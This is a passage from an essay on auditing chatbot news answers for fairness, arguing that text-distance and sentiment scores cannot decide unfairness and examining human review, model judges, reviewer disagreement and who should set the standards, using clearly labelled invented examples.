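Reviewers who read the highest-scoring bundles still have to decide whether each difference is unfair. They can't get the answer from the score, and a better formula for comparing texts wouldn't help, because the decision requires information that the texts don't contain.

### The argument from identical texts

The argument has four steps:

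1. Semantic distance and sentiment scores depend only on the texts that a program compares.
2. Whether a difference is unfair also depends on facts outside the texts. These include whom the event affects, what the reader asked, what is true, and what a group's history makes demeaning.
3. Those facts can change while the texts stay the same.
4. Identical texts, with identical scores, can therefore deserve different verdicts, so nobody can work out the verdict from the scores alone.

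Suppose a chatbot tells the pensioner that her pension will go up because average pay did, and tells the student that restaurants are cutting staff. The pensioner's answer is true and useful in the invented country, where pensions follow average pay. In a neighbouring country where pensions follow prices, the same answer would be false, and she might spend money that never arrives. The distance between the two answers is the same in both countries.

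The readers' questions matter in the same way. Each answer suits someone who asked what the report means for her, but if the two women asked what was in the report, neither got its main facts.

The scores don't measure whether an answer suits its reader. If the student and the pensioner got each other's answers, both answers would be useless, but the score would stay the same because the distance between two texts is the same in either direction. Giving seven answers to the wrong readers wouldn't change the semantic score or the sentiment range either.

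Swapping which group gets which answer can also turn a harmless difference into an insult. Suppose two students, one white and one Black, ask for help with job applications. One gets advice on negotiating pay, and the other gets a reminder to turn up on time. The reminder is merely dull if the white student gets it, but it repeats an old slur about laziness if the Black student does. Hellman's account of demeaning treatment would distinguish these cases, even though the two texts are the same in both.

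People face the same limit. Someone who saw only the two texts, without the question or the readers' details, couldn't judge them reliably either.

### Four bundles

Each of the four invented bundles below has two answers, and the distances come from the TF-IDF formula. The quoted answers are too short to include the basic figures on jobs and unemployment, so we assume every reader already has them.

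| Readers and question | Answers | Distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pensioner and a student who wants restaurant work ask what the report means for them | "Average pay rose, so your pension will increase." / "Restaurants cut staff, so start your search early." | 0.86 | Justified |
| A Christian nurse and a Muslim nurse ask who is hiring | "Hospitals need nurses, so send your application today." / "Shops offer short hours, so your family benefits." | 0.86 | Stereotyping |
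| A pensioner and a student ask whether the pay figure affects pensions | "Pay has no effect on state pensions." (to both) | 0 | The same falsehood for everyone |
| A Christian pensioner and a Muslim pensioner ask whether their pensions will rise | Two answers with the same 100 words, except that one also contains the word "not" | 0.01 | One answer reverses a fact |

The top two distances are equal because the pairs have the same structure. Each answer has eight words, of which "so" and "your" appear in both answers and have a weight of 1. The other six have a weight of 1.41, so the cosine is

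(1² + 1²) / (1² + 1² + 6 × 1.41²) = 0.14

A company that flagged every bundle above 0.5 would flag both the useful advice and the stereotype, and miss the other two. No other cutoff would separate the pensioner and the student from the two nurses any better.

The shared falsehood doesn't harm the student, but it could harm the pensioner, who may plan her year around it. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't guarantee fairness, since a model can give equally bad answers to every group.

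The extra "not" produces a distance of only 0.01, which is below the 0.014 that Haque and colleagues measured between repeated answers to the same prompt. Their correction for noise sets any negative result to zero, so the corrected score would be zero. If only one answer in a bundle of seven contained the "not", the uncorrected score would be even lower, at 0.008.

A program that looks for contradictions could find the "not", and one that recognises common stereotypes could flag the Muslim nurse's answer, so the four bundles are evidence against distance scores in particular. But the swapped answers are a problem for any score that ignores who received which text.

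### When honest bad news looks like bias

Another problem with sentiment scores is that the same news can be good for one reader and bad for another. Suppose VADER rates only one word in each answer, "good" in the pensioner's and "horrible" in the student's. The scores are 0.44 and −0.54, a range of 0.98, which is nearly twice the pilot's average disparity. But "horrible" may be a fair description if restaurant hiring has collapsed. A company could shrink the range by making the student's answer more cheerful, but then she might not realise she needs to apply early.

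The names of groups can also change the score. Hutto and Gilbert built VADER's word list by having people rate each word without context, so a rating for "poor" would have to cover both poor service and poor families. The identities Haque and colleagues use include "Working poor" and "Disabled", which share a bundle with "Ultra-rich". If a model repeats these labels and any of the words in them are on the list, the answers will get different scores even if they are otherwise identical.

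Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, measured this effect for disability. They put different terms into the same simple sentences, such as "I have a ... friend", and compared the scores with those of sentences that mentioned no group. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and "attention deficit disorder" lowered VADER's score by 0.25 on average, while everyday terms such as "deaf" and "autistic" lowered it by only 0.05. VADER probably reacts to ordinary negative words inside the clinical names, such as "loss". Clinical terms did not change the score from another program, TextBlob, but everyday terms lowered it by 0.21. TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50.

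A drop of 0.25 is about half the average disparity in the pilot. The effect on a chatbot's answer could be smaller, because a long answer contains many other rated words, or larger if the model repeats the label in every paragraph.

Researchers sometimes use several programs to reduce such errors. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) scores online discussions of social groups with VADER, TextBlob and a neural network, because labels from a single program are noisy and can be biased. One of its checks is whether the tone is more negative about groups such as gay, Black and fat people than about straight, white and thin people. This check is sensible for real discussions, but a program could pass it just because it rates the word "fat" as negative. Adding more programs also doesn't provide any information about the readers.

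### Sentiment and regard

A text can sound positive and still make a group look bad. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced a separate measure for this, which they called regard. Sentiment is how positive or negative the language is overall, while regard is how favourably the text leads people to see the group it describes. They illustrate the difference with sentences about "XYZ", a stand-in for any group:

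| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | Negative | Positive |

In an answer about the jobs report, "Great news, and simple enough for any pensioner!" has cheerful wording but shows low regard for pensioners. "These cuts are a terrible blow to hard-working students" shows high regard for students, though its wording is gloomy.

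Sheng and colleagues had two early language models complete openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". Three people labelled each of 360 sentences for sentiment and regard, and the researchers kept the 302 with a clear majority label. These are the correlations between the labels and VADER's scores:

| | Descriptions of character | Jobs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's sentiment labels and people's regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
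| VADER and people's sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and people's regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the top row, people judged the sentiment themselves, and it was still an imperfect guide to regard in sentences about jobs. This is because job descriptions often use neutral words for work that people look down on. Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. So even a perfect sentiment program would miss some demeaning answers, and answers about a jobs report are likely to contain many sentences of this kind.

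Regard measures prejudice better than sentiment does, but it doesn't account for a group's history. The people who labelled the sentences saw "XYZ" instead of the group's name, so that their own views of the group would not affect their answers. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that a sentence calling a Black man a pimp would get the same label as one calling a white man a pimp, although the first repeats a stereotype.

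### How the choice of test changes the result

Regard was one of three measures that Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, compared on the same kind of task. They had GPT-2 continue sentences about men and women, then divided the average score for women by the average for men, so that 1 means no difference. The result depended on several choices that a researcher might make without much thought:

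- **Measure.** When GPT-2 wrote 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) after each opening, a program that detects toxic language scored the texts about women about 1.4 times as high as those about men. Sentiment scores hardly differed.
- **Program.** VADER gave a sentiment ratio of 1.03, slightly in favour of women, and a neural network gave 0.94, slightly in favour of men.
- **Length.** The ratio for toxic language was only 1.07 when GPT-2 wrote 10 tokens instead of 50.
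- **Openings.** With a different set of openings, the ratio at 10 tokens was 1.27.
- **Which texts count.** In a comparison by race, the ratio for Hispanic and European Americans was 1.32 if the researchers used only the most toxic of 20 texts for each opening, and 1.05 if they used the worst ten.

Ratios as close as 1.03 and 0.94 could differ by chance, but a larger gap for GPT-3 is harder to explain that way. Under the same settings, two widely used programs for detecting toxic language gave ratios of 1.83 and 0.85, so one suggested a large bias against women and the other a smaller one against men. The researchers also found that some "toxic" texts did not insult the person they mentioned, including one in which a bride was the victim of a crime.

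GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long out of date, but researchers who test news answers still have to make the same choices. Haque and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the text, to a low 0.2. A higher setting would probably have produced more variation between all the answers. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, programs and settings side by side, and having people judge a sample of the texts. That would show how much a result depends on the researcher's choices, though someone would still have to decide which measure matters.

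### Construct validity

Social scientists say a measurement has construct validity when it captures the concept it is supposed to measure. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, social status or fairness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that much of the harm caused by computer systems comes from a mismatch between a construct and what a program actually measures.

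One example is software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but used the cost of care as a substitute for need. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. As a result, only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such system were Black. The software may have predicted costs very well, but cost was a poor measure of need.

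Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which they treat as matters of degree. The right-hand column applies them to the use of semantic distance as a measure of unfairness, a use that Haque and colleagues themselves advise against:

| Aspect | Question | Semantic distance as a measure of unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Not always, since useful advice and a stereotype can get the same score |
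| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No, it leaves out truth, requests, material impact and history |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, established measures of the concept? | Unknown, because nobody has compared it with one |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid measuring something else by accident? | No, it also rises when answers repeat the readers' labels |
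| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Unknown, though researchers could check it against complaints or missed jobs |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support reasonable hypotheses about the concept? | Doubtful, since political labels scored lowest although other tests found large political shifts |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A company could improve its score by dropping the sentence about pensions |

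TF-IDF and the sentence encoder both measure distance between texts, so their correlation of 0.82 doesn't establish convergent validity. Even perfect agreement between them wouldn't show which differences are unfair. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security.

Testing more stories wouldn't solve this either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same ideas to language models that grade other models, distinguishes random errors, which make results inconsistent, from systematic errors, which make a measure invalid. Averaging a semantic score over a thousand news stories would reduce the random errors and measure more precisely how much the answers differ, but it still wouldn't measure unfairness.

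Semantic distance works much better as a measure of variation. Haque and colleagues consider it valid to claim that a model's answers varied more or less during the test, but invalid to claim that the model is fair or biased in general. Their controls support the claim about variation reasonably well, apart from the problem with repeated labels.

### How alike two readers are

A well-known mathematical rule shows exactly where the missing judgement belongs. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y,

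D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system will give person x each possible outcome. D measures how much these probabilities differ between x and y, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. The difference in treatment, D, must be no greater than the difference between the people, d.

The researchers had decisions such as university admissions and credit card offers in mind, but the rule also works for news answers. One of their choices for D is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes. Suppose a chatbot opens its answer with hospital hiring for 80 percent of the times one nurse asks and with shops for the other 20 percent, while for a second nurse the figures are 30 and 70 percent. Then

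D = ½ × (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5

Suppose the chatbot also opens with the pay figure in 90 percent of answers to the pensioner and 10 percent of answers to the student, and with restaurant jobs in the rest. D is then 0.8. Whether the rule allows these differences depends on d, for which the values here are invented:

| Readers | Question | D | d | Does the rule allow the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
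| Two nurses | Who is hiring? | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Pensioner and student | What does the report mean for me? | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Pensioner and student | What was in the report? | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |

The largest difference in treatment is acceptable for one question but not for the other, and a smaller difference is unacceptable for the nurses. Semantic distance can only approximate D, the left side of the rule. It cannot determine the right side, which is a judgement about which people are alike for the purpose.

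Even the left side depends on a choice about how to sort the answers. These calculations sort them by the fact each one opens with. Sorting the same answers by the causes they name, such as taxes or interest rates, would give different values of D.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that d, the measure of how similar people are, is hard to find. Ideally it would reflect the truth. Failing that, it could be the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", which should be public and open to revision. They expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They also suggest that comparing members of different groups may need human insight.

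Jacobs and Wallach object that the phrase "as agreed upon by society" obscures most of the problem. People disagree about what makes two individuals similar, and some of the relevant facts are personal or subjective. Disagreements over news answers are often about this similarity. Someone who favours invariance thinks a conservative and a progressive who ask about the jobs report are the same for that purpose, so d is 0. Someone who favours adaptation may think their values make them different. Both could accept the rule and measure D the same way.

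A later paper, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), makes the rule more practical by requiring values of d for only a small sample of pairs of people, not every pair. Those values would still come from people, in this case a panel of experts. A sample can't guarantee that the rule holds for everyone, so the researchers aim for a weaker guarantee that they can prove.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest that users could choose which attributes a system takes into account. A reader could then tell it to ignore her religion when explaining news about jobs. But they warn that other details may reveal the same attribute. A chatbot that ignored her stated religion might still explain the news differently because she had asked about Ramadan timetables.

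The rule limits how differently a system can treat people, but it never requires the system to adapt its answers to them. A system that treats everyone identically always satisfies the rule, because D is then 0. The rule would therefore permit the shared falsehood about pensions, and giving the pensioner an answer that never mentions pensions. In the original proposal, a separate calculation covers how useful the outcomes are to the company that makes the decisions, not to the people it classifies.

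### Would a better metric help?

Some of these problems come from crude tools, and better ones could solve them. The argument from identical texts does not apply to a program that has the question, what each reader said about herself, the jobs report and the pension rules, as well as the answers. Such a program could mark down the false sentence about pensions and accept the true one.

Tests with correct answers already work this way. The legal benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a question about a clothing shop that bans headwear. By law, the shop may forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap, but it must make reasonable allowance for a hijab. A researcher with legal training wrote the scenarios from court cases, so a program can mark the answers without any judgement of its own. But the researchers had to choose a standard, and they chose American law as it stood at the end of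 2024. They note that some distinctions it allows may seem morally good and others bad.

Their benchmarks on values make the choice more obvious. The one on harmful assumptions takes for granted that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. Fairness tests often just change the group and check whether the output changes, and the researchers suggest this is partly because the method is easy to use on a large scale. This method also involves a choice of values, though less obviously, because it assumes that the answers should be the same for every group.

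A developer could write a detailed rubric for answers about the jobs report. It could require every answer to include the number of new jobs and the rise in unemployment, and forbid inferring what work someone wants from her religion. It could also require answers to anyone who has mentioned a state pension to explain how the pay figure affects it. A program could check much of this, perhaps with a language model as the judge. The rubric would catch the stereotype about the Muslim nurse. If it also required the facts to be correct, it would catch the shared falsehood and the extra "not" as well. But a person would still have chosen to require those two figures in every answer and not the causes of slow hiring.

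More data can't always settle such choices. Jacobs and Wallach describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that defendants labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. These statements could both be true because the two sides were using different ideas of fairness. Researchers proved that no such program can satisfy both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such differences openly as questions of value, because the mathematics makes them harder to follow for the people the system affects.

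The scores can still help reviewers choose which bundles to read. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers find stereotypes in 30 of 100 high-scoring bundles and in 5 of 100 bundles chosen at random. Most of the high-scoring bundles would be false alarms, but reviewers would find stereotypes six times as fast by reading them first. The score would help much less with the shared falsehood or the extra "not", because those would be at the bottom of a list ranked by score.

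The argument also allows that, if people agreed on criteria for fairness, an automated system with the relevant facts might apply them as well as a person, and more consistently. But getting those facts can be a problem. Jacobs and Wallach prefer that people report their own race or gender, and warn that inferring such things from other data is likely to cause harm. An auditor who invents readers can specify their details, but a company checking real conversations may have only hints. To find out whether its chatbot had guessed a reader's religion, the company might have to guess it too.

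## What human review can decide, and how far it can be trusted

A high semantic score is a reason to read a bundle of answers. The reviewer must then identify how the answers differ, ask what could justify the difference, check that justification against the event, and write down a judgement that other people can dispute. If she writes, for example, that one answer leaves out the rise in unemployment, anyone with the answers and the jobs report can check whether she is right.

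### Reviewing a flagged bundle

The following bundle, its review and the extra data are invented. Four people ask a chatbot, "How does the jobs report affect me?" Each mentions one thing about themselves. A program flags the bundle because the answers differ so much in wording:

| Reader | Answer |
|---|---|
| Student | "Employers added 40,000 jobs, and unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. Restaurants are cutting staff, so if you want summer work, apply early." |
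| Pensioner | "Employers added 40,000 jobs, and unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. State pensions follow average pay, which is up 3.6 percent." |
| Veteran | "Employers added 40,000 jobs, and unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. The government cut 12,000 posts, which will hit veterans hardest." |
| Disabled person | "Employers added 40,000 jobs. Work may be too much for you at the moment, so check which benefits you can claim." |

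**The reviewers list the facts.** All four answers give the number of new jobs, but the disabled reader's answer leaves out the rise in unemployment. None of them mentions that hospitals and care homes are hiring. The reviewers would miss that omission if they only compared the answers with one another, so they also need to check them against the report.

**Reviewers can check the claimed impacts.** The pension rule is public and confirms the pensioner's answer. The veteran's answer is false, because the statistics office's detailed tables show that nearly all the cuts were in tax offices, where few veterans work. An employment survey seems to support the veteran's answer because it correctly shows that veterans are twice as likely as other workers to have government jobs, but that figure is an average across all government jobs.

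Reviewers can swap the labels by imagining each answer going to a different reader. The pensioner's answer would be useless to the student but wouldn't offend her. "Work may be too much for you" would astonish her, because she has given no sign that she can't work, but the disabled reader has given no such sign either. The reviewers should also have the model answer each reader many times, because one bad answer could be chance. If the phrase appears in 12 of 20 answers to disabled readers and in none of 20 to students, the label is the likely cause.

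Reviewers should look for demeaning assumptions. If a reviewer writes only "insensitive tone," the note is hard to check or dispute. A better note quotes the words and names the assumption, for example that a disabled person probably can't hold a job.

**Reviewers can compare the four answers with one given without an identity.** The model mentions the hospital jobs when no identity is given, so that fact was available and the model left it out for all four readers. An answer without an identity shows what the model can include, but Törnberg and Schimmel found that such an answer isn't neutral.

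**Record dissent.** Five reviewers read the bundle and produce this record:

| Answer | Judgement | Reason | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Justified | Many students work in restaurants, and the answer says "if" | Two reviewers think it should mention hospital jobs |
| Pensioner | Justified | The pension rule | None |
| Veteran | False | The cuts were mostly in tax offices | None |
| Disabled person | Harmful | It omits the rise in unemployment and assumes she can't work | One reviewer, who is disabled, would keep the advice on benefits |

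With the record, a developer can apply the tests of material impact, request, factual core, side-by-side comparison and disclosure, and can see what to fix. The developer could correct the claim about veterans that afternoon, but the advice on benefits needs more discussion.

### Reading low-scoring bundles

Reviewers who read only high-scoring bundles will miss cases in which every reader gets the same bad answer. If they have time for 186 of the roughly 3,700 bundles in the pilot by Haque and colleagues, they could read the 140 with the highest scores and 46 chosen at random from the rest.

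Say they find serious problems in 42 of the 140 and in 2 of the 46 (again, invented figures). The estimated number of bad bundles among the low scores is then

2 / 46 × 3,560 ≈ 155

That is almost four times as many as they found at the top of the list. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, and the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 530. But without the random sample, the reviewers would have no estimate and might conclude that the 42 bundles were most of the problem.

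### How well model judges match people

A language model could read every bundle, so it would be useful to know how often its judgements match people's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an early large study by OpenAI researchers, tested this. Six models answered real requests to ChatGPT for users with different first names. The requests covered 66 tasks, from writing a story to reviewing a legal document. GPT-4o then judged whether pairs of answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

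Some pairs look like stereotypes by chance. Suppose a chatbot suggests nursing half the time and medicine half the time, whoever asks. In a quarter of pairs, Mary will get nursing and John medicine. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

net rate = stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1 percent of ordinary requests for every model. Requests for stories had the highest rate, at over 2 percent for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

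These rates are only as good as GPT-4o's judgement, so the researchers had people rate some of the same pairs (50 of them in the test on gender). The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed the people's average:

| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Stereotypes about Asian users | 0.75 |
| Stereotypes about Black users | 0.67 |
| Stereotypes about Hispanic users | 0.34 |
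| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 |

GPT-4o was a good substitute for people on gender but a poor one on stereotypes about Hispanic users. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic pairs, so a different judge might have done better there. However, samples this small can produce large differences by chance.

When the researchers told GPT-4o which group had received which answer, it labeled nearly every difference harmful. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, which is a contradiction. They got better results by hiding the groups and asking which answer a stereotype would assign to each. A reviewer looking for stereotypes, whether human or AI, should probably also start without knowing the groups, but will need to know them later to judge whether each answer is useful to its reader.

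Model judges agree less with each other when an answer has several things to respond to. In the study of political identity by Fu and colleagues, correlations between the three judges were at least 0.91 when the model knew nothing about the reader, at least 0.62 for shifts caused by identity alone, and between 0.38 and 0.76 when readers gave both an identity and an opinion. Three volunteers rated 100 answers from this last and hardest condition, and the judges' average correlated with the volunteers' average at 0.626. The judges' scores therefore account for about 39 percent (0.626 squared) of the variation in the human ratings. That may be enough to detect a large average shift, but it is a weak basis for judging a single answer.

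Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages:

| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
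| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but models and people agreed much less. The models seem to have shared a standard that people don't use, so averaging more models would only measure that standard more precisely. On the checkable requirements, agreement between models and people was 88 percent as high as agreement between people. News answers in English might give better results on all three.

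Other researchers are more optimistic. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed the agreement between human raters, even on subjective questions. This result can depend on whether the model is compared with one person or with the average of several, because an average contains less noise and is easier to predict. In the last row of the table, a model correlated at 0.42 with a single person, below the 0.47 between two people. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with the average of three people, the correlation was 0.52, which makes the model look better than a human rater.

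A newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, has also done well on stereotypes. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 150 responses that it had judged, and it agreed with them nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The disagreements about stereotypes were mostly over borderline cases in long answers. But the two researchers worked on the same study, so they may share a view of stereotypes that other people would dispute.

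Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that if raters have no real opinion on a question, a model's agreement with them means little. It recommends checking whether their ratings change when the question is reworded.

This evidence supports using models for the checkable parts of a review, such as finding which answer omits the unemployment rate. It is much weaker support for letting them decide alone whether advice to a disabled reader is demeaning.

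### Models that look for frames

Deciding how an answer frames an event is harder than finding a missing number. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, asked older models whether headlines about gun violence were framed. GPT-4 often mistook emotional language for framing. For example, it labeled one headline as framed because the headline was sad, though it only introduced a list of people killed in mass shootings. A chatbot's answer that honestly told the student about bad job prospects could be mislabeled in the same way.

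The researchers also picked out 134 headlines with a clear answer and 134 that people could reasonably dispute. GPT-4 agreed with the existing labels on 78 percent of the clear headlines and 20 percent of the disputed ones. Random guessing would have matched about half of the labels, so GPT-4 was consistently disagreeing with the labels on the disputed headlines. The researchers thought some of those labels were wrong. They suggest a more modest role for models: flagging a headline for people to recheck when several models agree with one another but not with the label.

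Models can also help reviewers notice a frame they had missed. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues asked ten people to choose the main frame of ten news texts about migration, then showed them the reasoning of a small model, Llama 3 8B. For each text, the group's answers included between three and six different frames. People generally found the model's reasoning sensible, even when they disagreed with its conclusion. One person who had seen a story about a GPS device for migrants as a moral issue thought more about the legal consequences after reading the model's explanation.

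That is useful if the reviewer has overlooked something, but a fluent explanation can also lead her to abandon a good judgement. The researchers guarded against this by locking people's first answers before showing them the model's reasoning. Reviewers of news answers could do the same and keep both judgements on record. If the second judgements all moved towards the model's view, someone should find out why.

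### The cost of human judgement

Alonso del Barrio and colleagues paid each person $25 an hour for two hours, so ten opinions on a text of about 250 words cost $50. At that rate, ten opinions on each of the roughly 1,300 answers in 186 bundles would cost about $65,000, and three opinions on each would cost about $20,000. A large company could easily afford one round of tests, but a university group could not afford to repeat them for every new model.

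Human checks tend to be small, partly because of cost. Fu and colleagues used unpaid volunteers from their own research lab. Samples this small can show whether a model judge is roughly right on average, but they contain too few answers about any one group, such as disabled readers, to show whether it is right about that group.

### Why reviewers disagree

Paying for more reviewers doesn't guarantee a clearer answer. For *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), five people judged whether individual facts from politically slanted sources were biased. Their agreement on 430 of the facts was 0.458 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The formula is

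kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This version of kappa sets chance agreement at 0.5 when there are two possible labels, so observed agreement was about 0.73. Two people disagreed on more than a quarter of the facts, even though they had a written manual and could compare each fact with other accounts of the same story.

Some disagreement comes from the instructions reviewers are given. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for four kinds of bias, using randomly assigned definitions. On a six-point scale, ratings for biased language averaged 3.77 when the definition was about word choice and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Four language models were generally even more sensitive to the definition. A company could therefore make its chatbot look fairer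 by choosing a narrower definition of bias, so reviewers should publish the one they use.

Even when two people rated the same article under the same definition, their ratings differed by 1.36 points on average. On a separate scale, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, agreement was fairly good for political bias, at 0.56, but only 0.11 for gender bias.

Reviewers' backgrounds can also affect their judgments. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes earlier research in which conservative annotators were less likely to flag anti-Black slurs and more likely to label African American English as offensive. If a company's reviewers were mostly conservative, they might approve an answer that insulted a Black reader. Mostly progressive reviewers could miss other problems, perhaps including answers that religious readers find insulting.

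But politics doesn't affect every judgement. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), annotators' party affected how they classified the subject of a social media comment, but had no clear effect on whether they thought the comment described a vaccinated person or expressed regret. Wessel and colleagues found that people's politics changed their bias ratings by no more than 0.1 points. They tested whether one side gave higher ratings overall, so they could have missed liberals and conservatives objecting to opposite articles. Still, this result is a good reason not to assume that a reviewer's party determines her verdict.

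Belonging to a group also doesn't make someone a reliable guide to what the group thinks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotators, reports that academics labelled gang-related language differently from community members, but warns against predicting an individual's labels from her group. Choosing one Muslim reviewer to speak for all Muslim readers would assume that they think alike, which is the mistake the review is supposed to find.

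### Keeping disagreement on the record

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that a better study design could reduce from disagreement that follows party, race or gender and reflects real differences in how people evaluate a text. The boundary between the two is gradual. In the invented review, checking the detailed tables would settle a dispute about whether veterans will suffer most from the cuts, but people might still disagree about whether an explanation for a disabled reader should mention benefits, even after they agreed on all the facts.

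Discussion can resolve many cases. For *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers independently labelled political bias in news texts. Their agreement was 0.65 to 0.68, and they settled their disagreements in weekly meetings. This works well when someone has misread a text. But a single agreed label hides any objection that the others outvoted, and people may give way because they are junior or tired.

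A majority vote has the same problem. Suppose five reviewers vote three to two that an answer to a disabled reader is acceptable, and the two who object are the only disabled people on the panel. Recording only "acceptable" reports the result accurately but omits the most important fact, that both disabled reviewers objected. Treating every objection as decisive would also be a mistake, because it would give any one reviewer a veto. It would be better to record the split and each side's reasons, and perhaps to add more disabled reviewers to see whether the pattern holds.

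Replacing the panel with a model wouldn't remove these differences. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) points out that models learn from text written by many people and may have the same biases as a combined group of annotators. A model that gives one confident verdict can make a dispute about values look like a settled question of fact.

### Who should decide

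Someone still has to choose what the chatbot will do when reviewers disagree. Its developer is the obvious candidate because it can change the model and has the best data. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, used 1.1 million private ChatGPT requests that outsiders couldn't have examined. But a developer also has a commercial interest in finding its product fair, and its choice of terms can settle a dispute before the review begins. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test for political bias depends on words such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently.

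Affected groups know more than the developer about what their members find demeaning, and they bear the harm if the developer gets it wrong. Eloundou and colleagues recognised this by balancing the raters in each racial comparison between the two groups concerned. But members of a group don't always agree; the autistic adults in the study by Wohn and colleagues disagreed about the same cautious advice. Some groups, such as students, have no organisation that could reasonably speak for all of them. An answer to one group can also harm people outside it.

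Journalists routinely check claims and decide which facts a short account needs, so they would be good judges of the factual core. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues cite calls for journalists to help develop and govern language models. However, news organisations compete with chatbots for readers, and some are in copyright disputes with the companies that make them. Many people also distrust the press, so a panel of journalists might not persuade the readers who most suspect a slant.

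An outside auditor has less reason to protect the product and can test several companies' models in the same way. Haque and colleagues released their prompts, scores and code so that others could repeat their tests. The main obstacle is access. In 2024, outsiders couldn't fully reproduce ChatGPT's memory feature through OpenAI's programming interface. For GPT-4o mini, Eloundou and colleagues measured roughly twice as many harmful gender stereotypes when the user's name came from memory as when it came from the user's standing instructions, so an auditor who could test only the instructions would have found about half as many. Auditors also need funding, and those who depend on the developer for it may be less independent than they appear.

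Readers could decide for themselves through settings, since they know their own circumstances. A pensioner who wants every economic story to mention her pension shouldn't need a panel's permission. ChatGPT already lets people delete memories or turn memory off. But readers can't object when an answer omits a fact they never saw, and they may not judge a model well even after seeing its answers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Settings also can't repair damage to the public's shared account of events, because each person controls only her own answers.

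Splitting the decision among several groups would avoid some of these weaknesses. Auditors and journalists could check the facts and publish what they find, and affected groups could have a strong say over what counts as demeaning. Readers could choose how much tailoring they want once they have the core facts. The developer would still make the final change to the model, but it would have to explain publicly why it ignored an objection. For the invented bundle, an auditor could establish which government jobs disappeared, and disabled reviewers could get "work may be too much for you" removed. Readers could then choose whether benefits are mentioned.
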